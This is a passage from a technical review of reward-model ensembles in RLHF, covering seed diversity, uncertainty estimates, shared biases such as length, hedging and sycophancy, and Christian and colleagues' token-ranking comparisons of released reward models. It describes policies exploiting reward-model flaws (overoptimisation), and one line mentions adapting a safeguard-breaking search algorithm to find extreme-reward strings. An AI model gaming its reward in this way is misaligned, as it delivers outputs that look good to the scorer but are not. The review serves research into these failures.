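Eisenstein and colleagues built five-member ensembles from their T5 reward models. Members of some ensembles shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while members of the others each had a different pretraining seed. Each ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries for a TL;DR post or the best of 32 answers to a Helpfulness prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. At the largest size, single reward models averaged win rates of 85.3 per cent on TL;DR and 77.9 per cent on Helpfulness. The table gives the ensembles' win rates in per cent.

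| Rule | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | TL;DR, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

The plain mean did best in every column. The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores on TL;DR, but less on Helpfulness. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for smaller reward models on TL;DR.

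The variance formula helps explain the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. By the estimate in the previous section, about 14 per cent of the variation in the largest models' TL;DR scores came from the pretraining seed and 10 per cent from the fine-tuning seed. Averaging five models with the same pretraining seed divides only the 10 per cent by five, which removes 8 percentage points of the variation. Averaging five models with different pretraining seeds divides both parts by five and removes about 19. The gains in win rate, 2.0 and 4.7 points, are in nearly the same proportion, although a match between only two pairs of figures could be luck. Neither ensemble changes the remaining 76 per cent, which consists of real quality and whatever mistakes all the models share.

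The larger T5 model that judged the results may share those mistakes, because it was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on the reward models' data. It also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. Under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation than the T5 model's scores.

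Overoptimisation is easiest to see with the smallest reward models. On Helpfulness, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The T5 judge's average score for policies trained against single reward models fell from 1.03 to −0.35. For policies trained against the mean of five reward models, it fell from 1.50 to 0.04 if the five shared a pretraining seed, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 if they did not.

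### Why Coste and colleagues found more

Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using ensembles whose members differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion weights. For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, five-member ensembles improved final quality by about 30 per cent over the average single model. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters, the improvement rose to about 75 per cent. They saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but the plain mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy.

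Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it, but a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large and produced a noticeably worse policy. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained against the mean reward, but only about 20 per cent when it was trained with the variance penalty. The variance penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed.

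Much of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' results probably comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. If the gold model scored long answers higher, a small reward model that learned to do the same counted as correct. The experiment could therefore measure how far the small models departed from the gold model, but could not detect errors in the gold model's own preferences. Human labels, by contrast, can contain shared cues that mislead every member of an ensemble.

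The artificial noise also suits ensembles. Randomly flipped labels are unrelated to length, format or tone, so they don't give the members a shared preference. Small networks trained on such labels for five epochs may each fit the noise differently, and averaging removes these differences. This would explain why the gain was larger with noise than without.

The two studies also trained their policies for different lengths of time. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked quality and KL over 3,000 steps. A policy whose training stops early may not yet produce the answers that all the reward models score too highly.

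### Does disagreement predict error?

A penalty for disagreement works only if members disagree most where they are most wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already tested whether they do, with discouraging results. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on comparisons of TL;DR summaries. Each copy had a newly initialised output layer and saw a different random half of the data, with each comparison in that half counted twice.

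They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. From each random batch of 16 pairs, they selected the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these pairs were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones. The ensemble method had worked in most of the games and simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

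The failure could have meant that all comparisons were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also measured the link between disagreement and error directly. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, relabelled according to those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained no more than 13 per cent of the variation in error.

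Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. They did not test this conjecture by varying the pretrained model, and they studied only summarisation. Eisenstein and colleagues later supported it by finding that reward models disagree more when their pretraining seeds differ, but they did not measure whether the additional disagreement predicts error better.

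Recent work has mostly looked for measures of uncertainty that take less compute or are better calibrated. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles whose members share one network but have separate output layers, and ensembles whose members differ in small sets of added weights. It cites a comparison in which the design with added weights protected better against overoptimisation. In both designs, the members share most of the network, so they get the same features from the base model.

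*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares ensembles with other ways of putting upper and lower bounds on a reward. It counts a prediction as confident only if the bounds for the two answers don't overlap, then checks how often confident predictions match the recorded labels. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and earlier studies could have done better by starting from models already tuned for reward modelling. Starting from such models may well improve calibration on ordinary comparisons. But if the training and test data share a labelling error, a confident prediction that reproduces it would still count as correct, and starting every member from the same tuned model gives them even more in common.

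*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and deriving the cautious score from that distribution. If a model learns the distribution from labels that favour a shared cue, the model can still put high probability on the wrong reward.

### When every member is wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for cases in which reinforcement learning moved a policy far from both its starting point and the preference data. They found five, and in each, an ensemble with varied pretraining seeds made the same mistake as its members.

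On Helpfulness, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50 per cent for the policies trained against three of the five individual members and for the policy trained against the ensemble's mean. On TL;DR, summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In a task that rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little on this task, where a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer that could contradict the article.

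The preference data explain the reward models' bias towards length and copying better than their bias towards lists. Raters' preferred TL;DR summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so the models learned real tendencies in the labels, which optimisation then exaggerated. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them in the labels would not have predicted the models' shared error of favouring lists. The models may have learned to reward something that usually accompanies lists, such as visible organisation, or their pretraining may have given them similar associations.

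Ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on inputs far from the training data. According to earlier research that Eisenstein and colleagues cite, members differ most near the decision boundary, where it is unclear which answer is better, but can agree confidently on these distant inputs. Suppose, for example, that raters compared summaries of 20 to 40 words, and within that range the longer ones were usually better. Five reward models learn to add 0.045, 0.0475, 0.05, 0.0525 and 0.055 points per word.

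A policy now writes an 80-word summary. The five models give it 1.8 to 2.2 points more than a 40-word one, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If readers find the longer summary so tedious that it deserves 1 point less than the shorter one, the average error is 3 points, about 21 times the models' standard deviation. All four rules still favour the 80-word summary, since even the minimum adds 1.8 points. The models' slopes differ little because the data constrained them tightly within the observed range, and nothing in the data indicates that the trend reverses at 50 words.

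Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that explicitly account for how far an input is from the preference data. Such a method would flag the 80-word summary as unfamiliar even when every member gives it a high score. It would also flag good but unfamiliar answers, so it would give up some possible improvement for safety.

### Shared errors in current reward models

Better training data have not removed these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 training pipeline but had different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The other two were the Allen Institute's model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model.

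All five reward models penalised hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. The models also scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged ones. All five were also sycophantic. On questions that a model otherwise got right, a user's wrong suggestion led it to favour the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Averaging the five scores would not remove the part of these errors that the models share.

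Reward models can have opposite length biases. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy solutions to mathematics problems, while several newer models penalised them, probably because their developers had curated the data to remove the old bias. An ensemble that included both kinds would cancel some of the error. An ensemble of only newer models could share a bias against length, which a test designed to catch the older bias might miss.

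Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases directly. For hedging, they took pairs of texts that differed only in whether the answer was hedged and computed the average difference between the reward model's final activations. If $p$ is that difference scaled to length one, they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

before the output layer computed the score. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and position, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent with all three corrections. It did not solve sycophancy, because removing agreement with wrong users also removed agreement with users who were right. The method can correct an error that all members share, but only after someone has identified the error and built examples of it.

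### Do more varied base models help?

More varied base models reduce errors that come from the base model, but not errors learned from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support both claims. Varying the pretraining seed raised the TL;DR win rate from 87.3 to 90.0 per cent, but summaries still doubled in length. However, their base models shared an architecture and a source of text, and models from different families might have less in common.

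There is little direct evidence on ensembles that mix model families. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four evaluators from a pool spanning three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured errors against another learned reward model, and independent noise in that model looks like an error that all the evaluators share. If that model shared mistakes with the evaluators, their errors would instead look less shared than they were. Both of their two-member panels came from a single family, so the test cannot show whether mixing families helped.

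Another of their tests used school mathematics problems with known answers, which avoids the yardstick problem. Averaging all five evaluators led to a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one. But from 32 candidates per problem, the average chose a correct answer on only 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct candidate. None of the other rules did reliably better than the plain mean, including one that weighted members by how their errors varied together. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) argues for taking correlation into account when setting such weights, but weighting cannot remove an error that every member makes to the same degree.

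*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined language models from four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) as evaluators. Each judged a solution by the probability it gave the word "Yes", so the evaluators had no preference training in common. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. This suggests that mixing families does not prevent overoptimisation. However, one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so part of the rise in reward could have come from that evaluator alone.

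Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison between the effects of base model and training. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models have different base models but the same training pipeline, and they favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 31 and 24 per cent of cases. The Allen Institute's model has the same Llama base as the first Skywork model but different training, and its rate was 58 per cent. Each rate covers only the questions that the model could answer, so the sets of questions differ. Even so, the gap was 27 points between the models with different training and 7 points between those with different bases, which suggests that, for sycophancy at least, an ensemble may gain more from varied preference data than from varied base models.

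## Comparisons of publicly released reward models

Publicly released reward models differ in more ways than the T5 models in the seed experiments, and they are the models developers choose between. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared ten of them by having each score one-word answers to a question about values. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion weights. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. The rankings of the answers were positively correlated for every pair of models, but the strength of the correlation varied widely.

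### Scoring every possible one-word answer

It is feasible to score every possible answer to a prompt if each answer is a single token, but there are too many answers of ordinary length. Christian and colleagues gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This exhaustive token search covered about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for a Llama-based one. The tokens include words and parts of words in many languages, emoji, blank spaces and fragments of code. The search doesn't use a language model to write the candidate answers, so the results don't depend on the choice of one.

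Comparisons between the two families are limited to the roughly 85,500 tokens that both vocabularies contain. The models score these tokens on very different scales. Average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and even two versions of Skywork's Gemma-based model averaged −9.3 and −30.4. Christian and colleagues therefore measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on rankings and is unaffected by these differences.

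A correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects how the models order tokens that nobody would give as an answer. If 2,000 of the shared tokens were sensible answers, only about one comparison in 1,800 would be between two of them. Two models could therefore rank every sensible answer identically and still have a low correlation, or rank those answers very differently and have a high one. Christian and colleagues obtained similar results with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list, so junk tokens probably don't explain all of the variation.

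### "Love" and "freedom"

The best-known contrast in the study is between two small models from one developer, Ray2333. The model built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed closely by "felicity", "sonder" (a recent coinage for realising that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) and "wonder". The model built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

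The difference is smaller than the two top-scoring words suggest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a rater would prefer "freedom" 53 per cent of the time. The same model scored lower-case "love" at 2.28, so capitalizing the word changed its score more than replacing "LOVE" with "freedom" did. The gap was larger in the Gemma-based model. "Freedom" was not among its 22 highest-scoring tokens, so it scored at least 0.73 points below "LOVE", which means a rater would prefer "LOVE" at least about 68 per cent of the time.

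This pair is also unusual. In the appendix, eight of the ten models, including four of the six based on Llama, rank a form of "love" first. If capitalization is ignored, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of models therefore choose the same best answer from tens of thousands of candidates, a top-1 agreement of 62 per cent. Of the other two models, one is the "freedom" model and the other ranks "LIFE" first and "LOVE" second.

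The two Ray2333 models differed more at the bottom of their lists. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to words for violence and slurs, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness. However, they wrote in 2026 that the two models had the same preference data. If so, different training objectives are an unlikely cause, and the base models are a more likely one.

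Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of safety data, so that reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. In several of the ten models, names of ethnic, religious or sexual minorities scored poorly both on the "greatest" prompt and on a second prompt that asked for the worst thing ever. This supports their explanation, because a model that only rated a group as a bad answer to "greatest" would not be expected to rate it poorly under "worst" as well.

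Other tokens, such as "depends" and "subjective", scored high under both prompts. A token's score evidently combines how acceptable it is as an answer to any question with how well it fits the question asked. Subtracting a token's score under "worst" from its score under "best" removes much of the effect of general acceptability, and the ten lists then look more alike. Words such as "joy", "happiness" and "love" are near the top for nearly every model, although one ranks "pizza" first, and "war", "abuse" and "cancer" are near the bottom. Some of the disagreement in the original rankings is therefore probably about which tokens are acceptable answers rather than what is good.

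Word frequency is another possible shared cue. Common English words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the first two results but not the third. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that it comes from the base models, which learned in pretraining to assign common words higher probability. Two reward models could agree for this reason without having learned anything in common from human preferences.

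### Which models resemble each other

Christian and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict how closely two models' rankings correlate. They borrowed the idea from representational similarity analysis, but compared rankings of tokens instead of internal activations. One table held the Kendall correlation for every pair of models. Four others recorded whether the two models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard. For models $i$ and $j$, the last of these was

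$$\mathrm{rank}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + |\mathrm{rank}_i - \mathrm{rank}_j|},$$

which is 0.5 for neighbours on the leaderboard and 0.09 for models ten places apart.

Each of the four characteristics predicted the correlations when used alone. When all four competed in one regression, closeness on the leaderboard did almost all the work. The best-fitting version kept two of them:

$$\tau_{ij} = \text{constant} + 0.05\,\mathrm{base}_{ij} + 0.69\,\mathrm{rank}_{ij} + \text{error},$$

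where $\mathrm{base}_{ij}$ is 1 if the models share a base model and 0 otherwise. This equation accounted for 80 per cent of the variance ($R^2 = .80$). Yet when Christian and colleagues returned to these results in 2026, they wrote that the choice of base model could explain over a quarter of the variance ($R^2 = .27$).

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The 27 per cent is what base model explains on its own. The coefficient of 0.05 is the difference that sharing a base model makes between pairs that are equally close on the leaderboard. Base model and leaderboard rank are closely related, since three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3 and 5 and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10 and 20. Average closeness on the leaderboard is 0.22 for models from the same family and 0.08 for models from different families. A regression that includes leaderboard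 rank therefore attributes to rank much of what base model would explain alone, and it cannot show which of the two is the cause.

Comparing the two coefficients directly is also misleading, because the base-model variable ranges from 0 to 1 while closeness between different models ranges only from 0.03 to 0.5. Moving from ten places apart to neighbouring places raises the predicted correlation by 0.28, while sharing a base model raises it by 0.05. The effect of closeness is therefore still larger, but by a factor of less than six, rather than the fourteen suggested by the coefficients.

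The figure of 80 per cent has a more serious problem. A table of correlations between ten models has 100 entries. Ten of them, on the diagonal, compare a model with itself, and the other 90 contain each of the 45 pairs of different models twice. Christian and colleagues say that they "flattened" the table before the regression, but they don't say whether they first removed the diagonal and the duplicates. Keeping the diagonal would greatly affect the result, because a model's correlation with itself and its closeness to itself on the leaderboard are both always 1, whereas no two different models have a closeness above 0.5.

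If all 45 pairs of models correlated equally strongly, leaderboard rank would have no bearing on agreement. Yet closeness on the leaderboard would still "explain" 80 per cent of the variance, the same as the published figure, if the regression included the diagonal, which holds each model's correlation with itself. This would happen only because each model resembles itself more than it resembles the others.

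The published numbers are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the diagonal was included. Given the two coefficients, the $R^2$ of .80 and the leaderboard ranks, base model alone should explain about 28 per cent of the variance if the diagonal was included and 37 per cent if it was not. The reported figure is 27 per cent. However, this calculation treats all versions of Llama 3 as one base model. If they count as different base models, neither assumption about the diagonal fits the reported figure well.

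If the diagonal was included, there is little support for the finding that leaderboard rank matters most. The finding about base models would be weaker but still hold. With the diagonal included, base model would explain only 10 per cent of the variance if all pairs were equally correlated, so the reported 27 per cent would still indicate that models with the same base agree more than others. Christian and colleagues also mapped the models by how well their rankings correlated, and models with the same base, the same developer or a similar size tended to be close together.

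The p-values are unreliable whether or not the diagonal was included. Ordinary regression assumes independent data points, but each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs. One unusual model would therefore lower nine correlations at once, and the regression would treat them as nine independent observations. Entering every pair twice would make the problem worse, because it would shrink the standard errors by about 30 per cent without adding any information.

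A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of whole models and checking how often a random assignment predicts the correlations as well as the real one. Four of ten models can be labeled "Gemma" and the rest "Llama" in only 210 ways, so the p-value for base model could not fall below about 0.005. Christian and colleagues report a value below 0.001, which is stronger evidence than ten models can provide.

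### Comparing the models with people

Agreement between reward models could reflect human preferences or something else that the models share. To find out which, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website that asks visitors which of two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. The site combines these choices into one ranking with the Elo system used in chess. The data covered 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users. The same ten reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

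The Kendall correlation between a model and the human ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two models, it averaged 0.55. Ignoring ties, a model on average put about 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as the human ranking, and about 78 per cent in the same order as another model.

The models agree with one another much more than their agreement with the human ranking would predict. If each model's scores were roughly normally distributed and consisted of the human ranking plus independent errors, two models would agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs. Noise in the human ranking could explain the difference only if it made up about three-quarters of that ranking's variance. That is hard to believe because the average item was compared 479 times, although a few were compared only six times. The models must therefore share something that is not in the human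 ranking.

Some of the models' shared departures from the human ranking may be harmless. Visitors to the site saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and were not a representative sample. They ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average and preferred emotional words such as "unconditional love" and "hope". Taste in one-word answers can legitimately differ in this way. Other shared departures look more like errors. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th and "human sexual activity" 45th, while the models placed them about 6,600th and 5,900th on average. These gaps fit the suspicion that reward models learn from safety data to avoid certain words.

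The highest-scoring EloEverything item varied more between models than the highest-scoring token. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, so at least 10 of the 45 pairs of models had the same top item. One model ranked "sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. These odd results matter for optimisation, which searches for the highest-scoring answer, but the average correlation of 0.55 does not show them.

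### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from one pair of models and one prompt. In 2026, Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models to test whether it holds more generally. They used two concepts from psychology, known as the Big Two. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

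Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for agency and communion. Many entries are stems, such as "achiev-". Christian and colleagues completed these by hand because automatic completion would have turned "win-" into "winter" and "wing". They had each model rank 263 words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were requests for something good, such as the best thing in the world, and half were requests for something bad. For each model and prompt, they recorded the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

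When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for something bad, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out some mundane explanations, such as that Llama-based models give agency words higher scores regardless of the prompt, perhaps because those words were more common in their training text.

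The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For normally distributed values, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, so the two families overlap considerably.

The contrast is sharper among the highest-scoring answers, where both families favour communion words but only Llama-based models also include agency words. When Christian and colleagues ranked all the tokens that the two vocabularies share, the top ten contained an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

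A second dictionary, with words for five moral values, gave less consistent results. With prompts about good things, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. With prompts about bad things, only the difference for care reversed. The difference for fairness was not significant, and the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, as they would if one family scored those words higher whatever the prompt. Agency, communion and care therefore provide the best evidence that the two families differ in values rather than vocabulary.

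The survey has less statistical power than its 54 prompts and ten models suggest. The prompts are rewordings of two questions, made by combining three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of requesting a single word. They show that the result does not depend on exact wording but don't test other questions about values. As in the earlier study, the number of models also limits how small the p-values can be. Several tests gave p-values below 0.001. Shuffling the family labels of ten models cannot produce p-values that small, so these tests must have treated smaller units, such as each combination of model and prompt, as separate observations.

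A survey of released models also cannot isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so a difference between families could partly be a difference in size. Skywork's own three models and at least two of Ray2333's were trained on Skywork's preference data, which probably makes the ten models more alike than models from ten separate projects would be. The models also come from only five developers and two families, so there are few independent cases to compare. Christian and colleagues went on to train their own reward models under controlled conditions to deal with some of these problems.

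### From single words to full-length answers

One-word answers to questions about the best thing in the world are very different from the answers used to train reward models. Good answers in preference data differ from bad ones mostly in qualities such as correctness, completeness and clarity, which a single word cannot show. The task is therefore a severe test of how reward models behave where the labels provide little guidance, and agreement on ordinary answers could be much higher or lower than the token rankings suggest.

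Christian and colleagues made one attempt at longer answers in their 2025 study. They adapted an algorithm for breaking language models' safeguards, which repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, to search for strings with very high or very low rewards. They describe using it on the small Gemma-based model, first with two or three tokens and then with longer strings. The highest-scoring strings were often ungrammatical mixtures of pleasant words, emoji and remarks about subjectivity. In 2026, Christian and colleagues cited these searches as preliminary evidence that the single-token findings extend to longer answers. The searches show that the model rewarded similar content in short and long strings, but a search on one model cannot show whether two models agree.

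Benchmark scores only loosely limit how much reward models can agree or disagree about full-length answers. On the four-answer questions of RewardBench 2, two models that are each correct 75 per cent of the time could choose the same answer on anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they would choose the same answer on 58 per cent.

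A direct comparison would need only the models' scores for each answer, not their overall accuracy. The most informative questions would be those that both models get wrong. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong answers, the models would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a shared cue. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models penalized hedging, which suggests that shared cues exist in longer answers.

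## Experiments that change the base model or the preference data

In 2026, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, which differed only in their base model. The difference over agency and communion words appeared again. It shrank with more preference data for one pair of base models, but a third still differed from both at the largest amount of data tested.

### Different base models, identical training

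In their main runs, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair used the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss, learning rate and batch size. One pair was trained on Skywork's collection of about 77,000 comparisons. Four more pairs were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a collection of about 850,000 that does not overlap with Skywork's. All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of each model and used it to score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

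On the Skywork data, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant to the end. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

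This plateau came within the first pass through the data, since 4,000 steps of 16 comparisons each cover only 64,000 comparisons. The rest of that pass and a full second pass did not close the gap. The Llama-based model was still changing during that time. Its ranking of all tokens at step 4,000 had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.75 with its final ranking, which means that about one pair of tokens in eight still changed order.

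Using Unified Feedback instead of Skywork made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Every model was trained for two passes over its data, so the largest runs also had eight times as many training steps as the smallest. The Skywork plateau suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap. However, each result comes from a single run, and changing only the seed can alter which answers a reward model scores highest.

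The paper's conclusion that preference modelling cannot readily overcome biases from pretraining is stronger than these runs support. The largest sample was only an eighth of Unified Feedback, yet training on it substantially reduced the gap. LoRA may also have kept the models closer to their starting points than training all the weights would have.

Two further results favour the stronger conclusion. The first comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. These leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. On Skywork the gap did not narrow, and after 106,000 comparisons the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others. Its highest-scoring answers are hard to interpret as a set of values, though. At the end of the Skywork run, its top five tokens were, in order, "ERCHANTABILITY" (part of "merchantability", a word found in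 software licences), "Create", "Learning", "help" and "Creators".

The other result concerns the two Ray2333 models, the released pair whose favourite answers were "love" and "freedom" and the best-known example of the contrast. Their developers trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained. But for most of the data, they kept the base model's word predictor and added a term to the plain Bradley-Terry loss to preserve the model's ability to write text. A method designed to preserve what the base model learned may well preserve its associations too, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge, and this would make the gap more likely to survive training.

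In the controlled Skywork runs, the contrast between "love" and "freedom" does not appear among the highest-scoring tokens. At the end of training, the Gemma-based model's top five were forms of "wonder" and "sonder" and the word "possibility". The Llama-based model's were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The gap between the two word categories is an average over many words, and a developer could not have used it to predict either model's highest-scoring token.

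### Reading a reward from two language models

If the gap comes from the base models, it should be visible before any preference training. Christian and colleagues used their 54 prompts to measure the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. The pretrained versions of both models, before instruction tuning, showed the same results.

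They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model in its own right. The ideal policy $\pi$ under reinforcement learning, for a starting model $\pi_0$ and a KL penalty $\lambda$, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

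The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can take any value without changing how answers to that prompt rank. The formula applies to any two language models, even if $\pi$ was not trained from $\pi_0$, provided that neither gives zero probability to an answer the other might write. With Gemma as $\pi_0$ and Llama as $\pi$, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

Used directly, the log-ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose Gemma gives some fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log-ratio is 6.9. A word to which Gemma gives 10 per cent and Llama 50 per cent has a log-ratio of only 1.6, although that difference would be obvious to any user. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If $p$ is Gemma's probability for a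 token and $q$ is Llama's, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The word now scores 0.48 and the code fragment about 0.000000003. Exchanging the two models changes the sign of every score and nothing else.

To test the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on held-out prompts. The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top of its list. Three of the seven other formulas they tried also did so when the prompt format matched the one used in fine-tuning.

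In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the roughly 85,500 tokens in both vocabularies. "Love" had the second lowest, above only the pair of asterisks that Gemma uses to start bold type. The table shows both words' scores for the same Llama model compared with three sizes of Gemma. A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does.

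| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9 billion weights | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27 billion weights | 1.29 | −0.64 |

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with one of the three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model in every case, and with the size of the Llama model in all but one.

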